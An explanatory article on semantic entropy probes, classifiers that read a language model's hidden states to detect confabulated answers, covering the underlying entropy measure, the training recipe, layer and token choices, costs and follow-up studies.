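# Semantic entropy probes: detecting confabulations from a language model's hidden states, and why this needs white-box access

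## Confabulation, semantic entropy and hidden states

A semantic entropy probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a large language model (LLM). It estimates whether the model would give answers with different meanings if asked the same question several times. Such disagreement is a sign that the model is making up its answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues at the University of Oxford introduced the method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), building on an older measure called semantic entropy. That measure needs several answers to every question, while the probe needs only one pass through the model. However, whoever runs the probe must be able to read the model's internals, which many commercial services do not allow.

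### Confabulations and other false answers

People use "hallucination" for almost every way a language model can be wrong. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues define one kind, confabulation, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the model's random choice of words. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions.

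The practical test for confabulation is to ask the model the same question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date. It gave a different date on each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of a model's development. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and many appear too rarely in the training text to be memorised. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they predict that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later stages could teach the model not to guess, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I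 don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. Current models still have gaps in factual recall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in late 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual questions from several professional fields, answers 79% correctly.

Other false answers look the same as confabulations but have a different cause. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. A model that has learned this misconception from its training text will tend to repeat it however often it is asked, so asking again does not expose this kind of confident error. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors, along with falsehoods that training has rewarded and systematic failures of reasoning, because they think different mechanisms produce them.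 Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Other papers use "confabulation" differently, which can mislead anyone who compares results. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, uses it for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes, whether or not a second attempt would repeat them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) nearly reverses the *Nature* paper's sense, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. It defines a confabulation as a confidently stated error that no rewording, change of instruction or sampling setting corrects. If any of these produces the right answer, it calls the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib answer is a semantic illusion by this test, because some samples are right. A misconception that survives every such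 change is a confabulation. The birthday error would be a confabulation in both papers, provided that no such change produced the true date. A finding that a detector misses "confabulations" may therefore concern errors that the *Nature* paper excludes. Work on semantic entropy probes follows the *Nature* paper's definition, in which a confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary.

### Why token probabilities mislead

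A language model already produces numbers that look like a measure of confidence. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

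$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

To see how unsure the model is, one might look at how widely it spreads its probability over different answers. The standard measure of spread is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

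The same answer can be phrased in many ways, so entropy computed over exact wordings can overstate a model's uncertainty about the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy, illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, and the model is uncertain between cities. If the 0.4 belongs to "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94 nats, even though Paris has 0.9 of the probability. Adding the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" before computing the entropy reduces it to 0.33 nats.

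An answer's length also distorts its probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12, so a full sentence looks more doubtful than a single word that conveys the same fact. Researchers often compensate by averaging the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do this too, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

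### Semantic entropy in three steps

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after those with the same meaning are grouped together. Computing it requires sampling answers, grouping them and doing a short calculation.

The sampling step collects several answers to the same question, with wording that varies by chance. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before sampling, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. At a temperature near zero, the model would produce nearly the same text each time, leaving almost no variation to measure.

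The grouping is based on entailment: one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the reverse, so these two go into separate groups. The judgement also takes the question into account, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but means the same as the full sentence when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

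A second model makes these judgements. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to detect entailment, and checked it by labelling 300 answers by hand. Its judgements matched the human labels for 92.7% of answers in one set of questions and 95.5% in another. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to prompt a general model, GPT-3.5. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

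Mistakes in this grouping step directly affect the result. The two launch dates above come from a question about the broadcaster BSkyB in the *Nature* paper, where putting them in separate groups made the model look unsure although its answers did not conflict. OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). When asked what encephalitis inflames, the model answered "brain" in some samples and "central nervous system" in others. The grouping step treated these answers as having the same meaning, although they differ for this question.

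The calculation then treats each group *c* as a single outcome. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up every answer a model might give, so in practice one works with the *N* answers drawn and the *K* groups *C*₁ to *C*ₖ that they form. Farquhar and colleagues add the probabilities of the sampled answers within each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1:

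$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(C_k)\,\log P(C_k), \qquad P(C_k) = \frac{p(C_k \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(C_j \mid x)}$$

The 2023 paper gave a different estimate, the unweighted average of −log *p*(*C*ₖ | *x*) over the groups. This average gives rare and common groups equal weight. If Paris has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, the average is 1.20 nats, while the weighted sum is 0.33. OATML reports much better results since switching to the weighted sum.

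Both estimates need the model's token probabilities. The discrete version does without them and simply counts. If *n*ₖ of the *N* samples fall into group *k*, then

$$P(C_k) = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

and the entropy formula stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the version with probabilities, and with more samples the counts come closer to the model's true proportions.

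Kossen and colleagues use the discrete version of semantic entropy to make the training labels for their probes. Their paper correctly describes a group's probability as the fraction of answers in that group, but the formula beside the description is misprinted. It divides by *K*, the number of groups, instead of the number of sampled answers. With ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, that would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33. The *Nature* paper and *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, both divide by the number of sampled answers, although *HalluScan* calls that number *K*.

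Take those ten answers as replies to a question about the year of a minor treaty. Six give 1848 in various wordings, three give 1849 and one gives 1852. The group probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Other divisions of ten answers give these values:

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
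|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The ceiling of 2.30 is the natural logarithm of the number of samples, here ten. *HalluScan* divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, so 0.90 becomes 0.39. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 samples but sorts them into only three groups, according to whether they support, contradict or leave open a particular claim, so its ceiling is 1.10. A value of 1 nat is therefore close to the maximum in that study but less than half the maximum in *HalluScan*, where a threshold taken from *Reliability Scales Inversely* would be useless.

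Ten samples also give a rough estimate of semantic entropy, because an answer that the model produces 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of appearing among them.

The calculation never uses the correct answer. Semantic entropy is zero if all ten replies repeat the same misconception, and it is at its maximum if ten replies to "Name a river in France" correctly name ten different rivers. The measure detects errors on questions with one right answer when those errors vary from one sample to the next. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues break a passage into single factual claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measure semantic entropy on fresh answers to those questions.

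All this sampling costs money and time. By OATML's estimate, one reading takes roughly ten times the computing of a plain answer.

### Layers and hidden states

The probe avoids the extra samples by using vectors, or lists of numbers, from inside the model. The model first replaces each input token with a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

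A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one new token. A twenty-token answer takes twenty passes, and ten such answers take about two hundred.

Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. The larger Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state. When the smaller model processes a twelve-token question, it computes 12 × 32 = 384 hidden states, or about 1.6 million numbers, before it produces the first word of an answer. The user sees only the resulting token. Kossen and colleagues hypothesize that the hidden states contain a usable trace of how much the model's answers would vary.

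### Linear probes

A linear probe is about the simplest tool for finding such a trace. It multiplies each number in a hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability with the logistic function σ:

$$P = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) and a constant of −0.2. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results to the constant gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the probe assigns a 65% probability to the property it was built to detect. A probe on one hidden state of Llama-2-7B works the same way with 4,096 weights. It needs a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for a single forward pass of the model.

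To find the probe's weights, researchers collect hidden states, give each a yes-or-no label, and use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to fit weights that best reproduce the labels. The language model itself does not change. What the probe detects depends on the labels. Training on whether the model's answers were right produces a correctness probe, which Farquhar and colleagues included in their comparisons as "embedding regression". A semantic entropy probe is instead trained on whether semantic entropy was high or low.

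A probe that reproduces its labels well has found a weighted sum of hidden-state values that correlates with them. The sum may reflect the model's uncertainty, or it may reflect something that accompanied uncertainty in the examples, such as the question's topic. In the second case, the probe will fail when the topics change.

### AUROC

Studies of these detectors mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

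Suppose a detector scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This gives six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.83, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a stated 80% risk means an error in eight cases out of ten, and someone still has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm. AUROC also depends on what counts as a positive case. Kossen and colleagues report separately how well their probes detect questions with high semantic entropy and how well they detect wrong answers. A probe can do very well at detecting high semantic entropy and much worse at detecting wrong answers, because the model gives some wrong answers confidently, with low semantic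 entropy.

### Three levels of access

Which of these methods someone can use depends on what they can get out of the model.

| Level of access | What the user can obtain | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's answers | Discrete semantic entropy |
| Text with log-probabilities | The answers and the logarithm of each generated token's probability | Also the standard form of semantic entropy |
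| White-box | The weights and hidden states as well | Also linear probes |

Log-probabilities are convenient because they can be added, which avoids multiplying many small numbers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that runs many detectors under common conditions, places standard semantic entropy at the middle level of model access. Its version uses sampled answers with their log-probabilities and requires no training.

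Farquhar and colleagues ran into these limits with GPT-4. At the time of their experiments, OpenAI's service returned neither output probabilities nor hidden states for that model. They devised discrete semantic entropy for such cases and could compute it on GPT-4's answers, but they had to leave out the standard estimator and the correctness probe.

The training labels for a semantic entropy probe can be computed from text alone, using the discrete formula. But the probe's input is always a hidden state, both during training and each time someone runs the finished probe on a question.

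## How a semantic entropy probe is trained and run

Training a semantic entropy probe requires one or two thousand questions, a model with readable hidden states, and a second model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. For each question, Kossen and colleagues store the hidden states from one answer and use ten other answers to label the semantic entropy as high or low. They then train a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden states.

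### Building the training examples

The questions come from four public datasets: TriviaQA (quiz questions), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google). Kossen and colleagues run experiments with both short and long answers. To get short answers, which average about 15 characters, they tell the model to be as brief as possible and give it five example questions with answers. To get long answers, which average about 100 characters, they ask for one brief but complete sentence.

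The model first answers each question greedily, taking the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. The hidden states to be probed come from this run.

Then the model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, with two common limits on which tokens it can sample. Top-K sampling with K = 50 keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. These limits remove some rare answers. For example, if "Paris" has a probability of 0.92 as the first token, top-p sampling discards every alternative, and all ten answers begin with "Paris". Other sampling settings will therefore produce somewhat different labels.

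An entailment model sorts the ten answers into groups. Kossen and colleagues use DeBERTa-Large for short answers and GPT-3.5 for long ones. They give GPT-3.5 two answers and ask whether the first entails the second, allowing only the replies "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". They leave the question out of the prompt, but this matters less for full sentences than for a one-word answer such as "Paris". The group sizes then determine the discrete semantic entropy.

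Later work has replaced the grouping step and kept the rest of the method. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents, treats two answers as equivalent only if two judges both find that each answer entails the other. The judges are DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Requiring both to agree guards against false matches, but it also tends to produce more groups and so higher entropies.

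Computer code needs a different test, because programs that look unlike each other can do the same thing. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) group sampled programs by their behaviour, using symbolic execution to work out what each program does for whole classes of inputs at once. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies semantic entropy probes to an agent that searches the web, and takes the hidden states after the agent has read the search results. High entropy there may come from gaps or conflicts in the results as well as from the model.

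### Turning entropy into a label

Kossen and colleagues train their probes on two classes instead of the numerical value of semantic entropy, because they ultimately want to separate right answers from wrong ones and to compare their probes fairly with correctness probes, which also have two classes. This loses little information, because logistic regression still returns a probability between 0 and 1.

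To find the threshold γ between low and high, they try different values and keep the one with the smallest total squared error:

$$E(\gamma) = \sum_{j \in \text{low}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{high}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

Here *H*ⱼ is the semantic entropy of question *j*, and the barred values are the averages within each class. The rule splits the questions so that entropy is as uniform as possible within each class. Regression trees choose their splits in a similar way.

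Take six questions with semantic entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.83 and 2.30 nats. With ten samples, 1.61 results from five groups of two, and 1.83 from one group of three, one of two and five single answers. If the threshold lies between 0.33 and 1.61, the low class has an average of 0.11 and a squared error of 0.07. The high class has an average of 1.91 and a squared error of 0.25. The total is 0.32, far below that of any other cut:

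| Low class | High class | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.33, 1.61, 1.83, 2.30 | 2.13 |
| 0, 0, 0.33 | 1.61, 1.83, 2.30 | 0.32 |
| 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 | 1.83, 2.30 | 1.87 |
| 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.83 | 2.30 | 3.21 |

Kossen and colleagues also tried an even split, which puts half the questions in each class. It gives the same labels as the least-squares rule on the six values above, but not on 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.69 and 2.30. The even split labels the last three of these as high, including the 0.33 from a question on which nine of ten samples agreed, while the least-squares rule labels only 2.30 as high. In their test on long answers from Llama-2-70B, the even split performed slightly worse, and they concluded that the choice of split matters little.

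They also tried soft labels, which replace each question's hard high or low label with a value between 0 and 1 from a logistic curve centred on the threshold. A question whose semantic entropy is half a nat above the threshold might get 0.62. Early results showed no improvement, so they kept the hard labels.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, repeated the recipe on four newer models with three to eight billion parameters, but set the threshold at the median entropy. If more than half the questions have zero entropy, the median is zero, and a single sample that differs in meaning from the rest is enough to give a question a "high" label.

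*KA2L* (2026), a method for choosing which questions to train a model on, picks the threshold that minimises the squared error between the entropies and their binarised values. This matches Kossen and colleagues' rule if the binarised values are the class averages. If they are 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0.5 nats whatever the data.

The threshold for "high" semantic entropy depends on the model and the questions, so an output of 0.8 from one probe may not indicate the same amount of disagreement as 0.8 from another.

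### Which token to read

Of all the tokens in a prompt and its answer, Kossen and colleagues read only one, and they compare two positions for it.

The token before generating (TBG) is the last token of the prompt. This is normally a colon, because the prompts end with "Answer:". The colon's hidden state can carry information about the whole prompt because each layer also draws on the earlier tokens.

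The second-last token (SLT) is the last token of the answer, just before the end-of-sequence token. The SLT's hidden state can reflect the answer as well as the question. Reading it takes no additional forward pass, because the model already computes this state to produce the end-of-sequence token.

Both probes learn the same labels, and the TBG probe predicts them only slightly less well. A TBG probe needs only one forward pass over the prompt, so a system can decline a question, look up the answer or pass the question to a larger model before generating anything. An SLT probe needs the complete answer. It can still stop a doubtful answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't save the computation needed to generate that answer.

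Rakasi and colleagues used a TBG probe in this way for code. When predicted uncertainty was high, the system switched from greedy decoding to a more elaborate method for the rest of the program. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the switch raised the pass rate of Llama-3.2-3B but lowered the pass rates of the other two models.

The way a service generates its answers can affect the SLT state, which depends on the answer, but not the TBG state, which depends only on the prompt. Kossen and colleagues train on greedy answers, so a service that samples its answers at temperature 1 would give an SLT probe some answers unlike those it was trained on. Such a service might do better to train the probe on hidden states from sampled answers.

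### Which layers to read

Kossen and colleagues first trained a separate probe on each layer. Performance generally improved towards the later layers for short answers, but peaked more often at intermediate layers for long ones. They suggest that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the facts.

For their main comparisons, they chose the five adjacent layers with the highest average AUROC and joined the hidden states end to end into one long vector. They did this separately for semantic entropy probes and correctness probes:

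| Model and answer length | Layers in the model | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Mistral-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 32 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 80 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | 80 | 74–78 | 76–80 |
| Llama-3-70B, long | 80 | 76–80 | 31–35 |

For long answers, peaks at intermediate layers are more frequent, but the layers chosen for semantic entropy probes are still among the last seven of 80. The best layers for a correctness probe can be far from those for a semantic entropy probe, as with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, so copying layer numbers from one kind of probe to the other is risky.

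In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many kinds of input for correctness probes and found that joining all layers did not consistently improve on using a single layer. Kossen and colleagues also probed other vectors inside the model, such as each layer's feed-forward outputs, but hidden states worked better.

Phillips and colleagues choose a single layer by cross-validation on the training questions alone, because trying 32 layers and reporting the best one on the test questions would make the probe look better than it is. They divide the training questions into five parts, train on four, score the probe on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They then refit the probe on all the training questions at the layer with the best result.

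Testing a probe only on questions from the datasets it was trained on can hide a poor choice of layer or token. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the training and test questions came from the same datasets, the middle layer scored 0.58 and the last layer 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Similarly, averaging the hidden states over the whole answer scored 0.58 on the same datasets, against 0.57 for the last answer token, but 0.25 against 0.09 after a change of task.

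These results are evidence against using late layers and single tokens, as Kossen and colleagues do. However, Stacey and colleagues trained their probes on correctness, and the best layers for correctness and semantic entropy labels can differ widely. Anyone building a semantic entropy probe should at least try a middle layer and averaging hidden states over the answer's tokens, and test both on a dataset not used in training.

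### Fitting the weights

For Llama-2-7B, the five joined layers give a vector of 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. The probe needs a weight for each number but has only 2,000 training examples. The two 70-billion-parameter models have 8,192 numbers per layer, so their probes need 40,960 weights, and in the long-answer experiments these probes have only 1,000 training examples.

With more weights than examples, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every training label, even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Such a probe could be useless on new questions. Kossen and colleagues therefore use L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights. They fit the probe with scikit-learn, a standard Python library, whose logistic regression minimises

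$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2 \;-\; C\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln P_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-P_i)\,\big]$$

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if question *i* has a high label and 0 if it has a low one, and *P*ᵢ is the probe's predicted probability of "high". The first sum is the penalty, and the second measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For a question with a high label, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the second sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30.

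Without the penalty, a probe that already separates the two classes could always reduce its training loss by doubling all its weights, so the weights would grow without limit. With the penalty, larger weights are worthwhile only if they reduce the loss by more than they increase the penalty. The constant *C* sets the balance between the two, and a smaller *C* means stronger regularisation. Kossen and colleagues keep the library's default of 1.

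Phillips and colleagues use 0.1. They also standardise the inputs by rescaling each number in the hidden state to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training questions. The penalty treats all weights alike, so without this step it would have less effect on numbers that vary over a wide range, which need only a small weight to influence the result.

Two studies of correctness probes disagree about whether a more complex classifier would do better than a linear one. Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks added little when the input was a hidden state, and generally did worse than linear probes on new datasets. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be substantially less reliable than a small neural network on new datasets, depending on how they were trained. With one or two thousand examples, a linear probe is a sensible place to start, and it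 is the only option that fits the definition of a semantic entropy probe.

### How many questions, and which ones

Kossen and colleagues collect 2,000 examples for the short-answer experiments and 1,000 for the long-answer ones. They take the questions from datasets with known answers only so they can test the probe and compare it with others. The training labels come from the model's own answers, so any unlabelled questions would work, as long as each has only one right answer. Kossen and colleagues suggest that another language model could write the questions, which would allow much larger training sets.

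An answer key is still needed, but only to measure how often the finished probe flags wrong answers.

Because each question's entropy is estimated from only ten samples, a question near the threshold may be labelled high one time and low the next. For long answers from Llama-2-70B, Kossen and colleagues left out training examples whose semantic entropy fell between the 55% and 80% quantiles, or about 250 of every 1,000 questions. The gap between the classes gave the probe a clearer signal and improved it slightly. They did not need the filter for Llama-3-70B, and it did not help the correctness probes.

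Fewer questions may be enough. Phillips and colleagues use 1,000 questions, 700 for training and the rest for calibration and testing. For correctness probes on Qwen-3-8B, Srey and colleagues report useful results from about 128 to 256 examples and only modest gains beyond that, but the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. More examples of the same kind may do little to improve a probe's performance on unfamiliar questions. Stacey and colleagues trained on 1,800 examples and saw similar weaknesses with two and four times as many.

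### Why every model needs its own probe

A probe trained on one model does not work on another. The most obvious obstacle is that the models' hidden states can differ in size. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses models whose hidden states range from 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe with 4,096 weights, one per number, cannot be applied to a hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

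A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when the two models' hidden states are the same size. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of values per hidden state, but when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between them, the probes performed at chance level. The two models were trained separately, and nothing in training makes the 500th number in one model's hidden state correspond to the 500th in the other's, so a weight that picks up uncertainty in Llama is applied to something unrelated in Mistral.

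Semantic entropy probes also need new labels for each model. On the short-answer version of TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B answered 65% of questions correctly and Llama-2-70B answered 76%. The larger model will give consistent answers to some questions on which the smaller one guesses, so the same question can have a high label for the smaller model and a low label for the larger one. Changes to a model after the probe is trained, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision, can also degrade the probe.

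Bakker and Louizos propose a partial solution to the mismatch between different models' hidden states. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and run them through both models. For each prompt, they combine the hidden states from all layers into one vector. They then describe each new prompt by the angles between its vector and the anchors' vectors. With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model, and a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another's. The new model needs one pass over the anchors but no labels.

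On average, these transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of the AUROC above chance, depending on the task. Since chance is 0.50, keeping 85% would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.84. Transfer sometimes failed completely. Transferred probes scored about 0.52 at predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem, while probes trained on that model scored about 0.79. The experiments covered answer choices, correctness and unsafe replies, but not semantic entropy. The method saves labelling work but still needs white-box access to read the new model's hidden states.

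### What training and running cost

Most of the computation happens before the first live query. Labelling 2,000 questions requires generating 2,000 greedy answers and 20,000 samples. The long-answer setting uses fewer questions but requires generating more text, because 10,000 samples of 100 characters total a million characters, while 20,000 short samples total 300,000.

Grouping the answers adds to this. The procedure makes nine comparisons if all ten answers to a question match and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison can require two judgements, one in each direction, so a question needs between 18 and 90 judgements. For 1,000 long-answer questions, that is 18,000 to 90,000 requests to GPT-3.5.

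Fitting the probe takes comparatively little computation and can be done on a CPU. Kossen and colleagues estimate that all the results in their paper, which cover five models and four datasets, took about 300 GPU hours and 310 CPU hours. Each 70-billion-parameter model required two Nvidia A100 GPUs.

The 20,000 training samples are as many as a service would draw if it computed semantic entropy directly, with ten samples each, for 2,000 live queries. From then on the probe is ahead:

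| Live queries | Samples with direct semantic entropy | Samples with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

After training, the probe computes one weighted sum per query. With five joined layers of Llama-2-7B, this takes 20,480 multiplications, which is negligible next to a forward pass. If the system was going to answer the question anyway, neither a TBG nor an SLT probe adds a noticeable delay.

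The calculation starts again whenever the model changes enough to need a new probe. A probe trained on 2,000 questions saves computation only if the same model then handles more than 2,000 queries. Phillips and colleagues use 700 questions, which require 7,000 training samples and lower the threshold to 700 queries. A public service could pass either threshold within minutes, but a researcher checking a few hundred answers from one model would do better to sample them directly.

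## The case for training probes on semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a better training target for probes than correctness because semantic entropy is a property of the model itself. They tested the probes on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. All five date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has tried the probes on newer models and extended the method.

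### Uncertainty as a property of the model

Once a model has read a question, its weights and sampling settings fix the probability of every answer it could give. Semantic entropy follows from those probabilities, so the model's hidden states for the prompt must contain the information that determines it. However, a linear probe may not be able to extract this information from the hidden state of a single token.

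Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model. Suppose someone asks a model who leads a certain country, once before and once after a change of government. The hidden states and the answer are the same both times, but the correctness label changes, and a probe that reads only hidden states cannot detect that change.

Correctness labels can also be wrong. Kossen and colleagues score short answers by how many words they share with the answer key, so "the Big Apple" gets no credit if the key has "New York City". For long answers, they ask GPT-4 or GPT-4o whether the answer means the same as the expected one, and these models make mistakes too. Semantic entropy labels are noisy too, because they depend on ten samples and an imperfect grouping step. Noise is therefore a reason to prefer them only if correctness labels are noisier.

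A correctness probe may also learn to recognise topics. If a model knows a lot about geography and little about sport, a probe trained on its quiz answers could do well just by telling the two topics apart, but this would not help it on biomedical questions. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy probes may instead detect something more general, such as the model's failure to retrieve the relevant facts, but they leave this for future research. A semantic entropy probe could still rely on topic in the same way, since a model that knows little about sport will probably give more varied answers about it.

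Kossen and colleagues also think that semantic entropy probes may be the best way to detect hallucinations without correctness labels, even on the datasets used for training.

### How well the probes predict semantic entropy

For short answers, probes on the second-last token (SLT) distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Some of the highest values came from Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, where yes-or-no questions make low entropy easy to spot.

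Probes on the token before generating (TBG) scored only slightly lower. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes anything, which fits the claim that the probe detects a state of the model rather than a feature of the finished answer.

Probes at both token positions also worked for long answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, although the signal peaked at intermediate layers more often than it did for short answers.

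Kossen and colleagues also compared how well each kind of probe predicts the label it was trained on. On short answers from the four models in this comparison, semantic entropy probes predicted whether entropy was high or low better than correctness probes predicted whether an answer was correct. AUROC suits this comparison because it does not depend on how common each class is, and the models' accuracy varied widely, from 21% for Mistral-7B on SQuAD to 76% for Llama-2-70B on TriviaQA.

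This result supports the view that semantic entropy is easier to predict from hidden states than correctness is. But it doesn't show that semantic entropy is the better guide to errors. A label can be easy to predict because it depends on the form of the question, and semantic entropy is low when the model is confidently wrong.

### Adding the answer to the prompt

A probe might do well by recognising kinds of questions that tend to produce high entropy, without detecting the model's uncertainty. To test this, Kossen and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed how much information the model had about them.

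One experiment ran Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA questions with and without the passage of text that comes with each question. These passages are normally left out because they make the answers too easy to find. The experiment applied an SLT probe that had never been trained on prompts containing a passage.

| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26% | 78% |
| Average semantic entropy (nats) | 1.84 | 0.50 |

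An average of 1.84, out of a possible 2.30, means the answers to a typical question differed widely. A value of 0.50 results when eight answers agree and the other two share a different meaning. Adding the passages also clearly lowered the probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9 without them.

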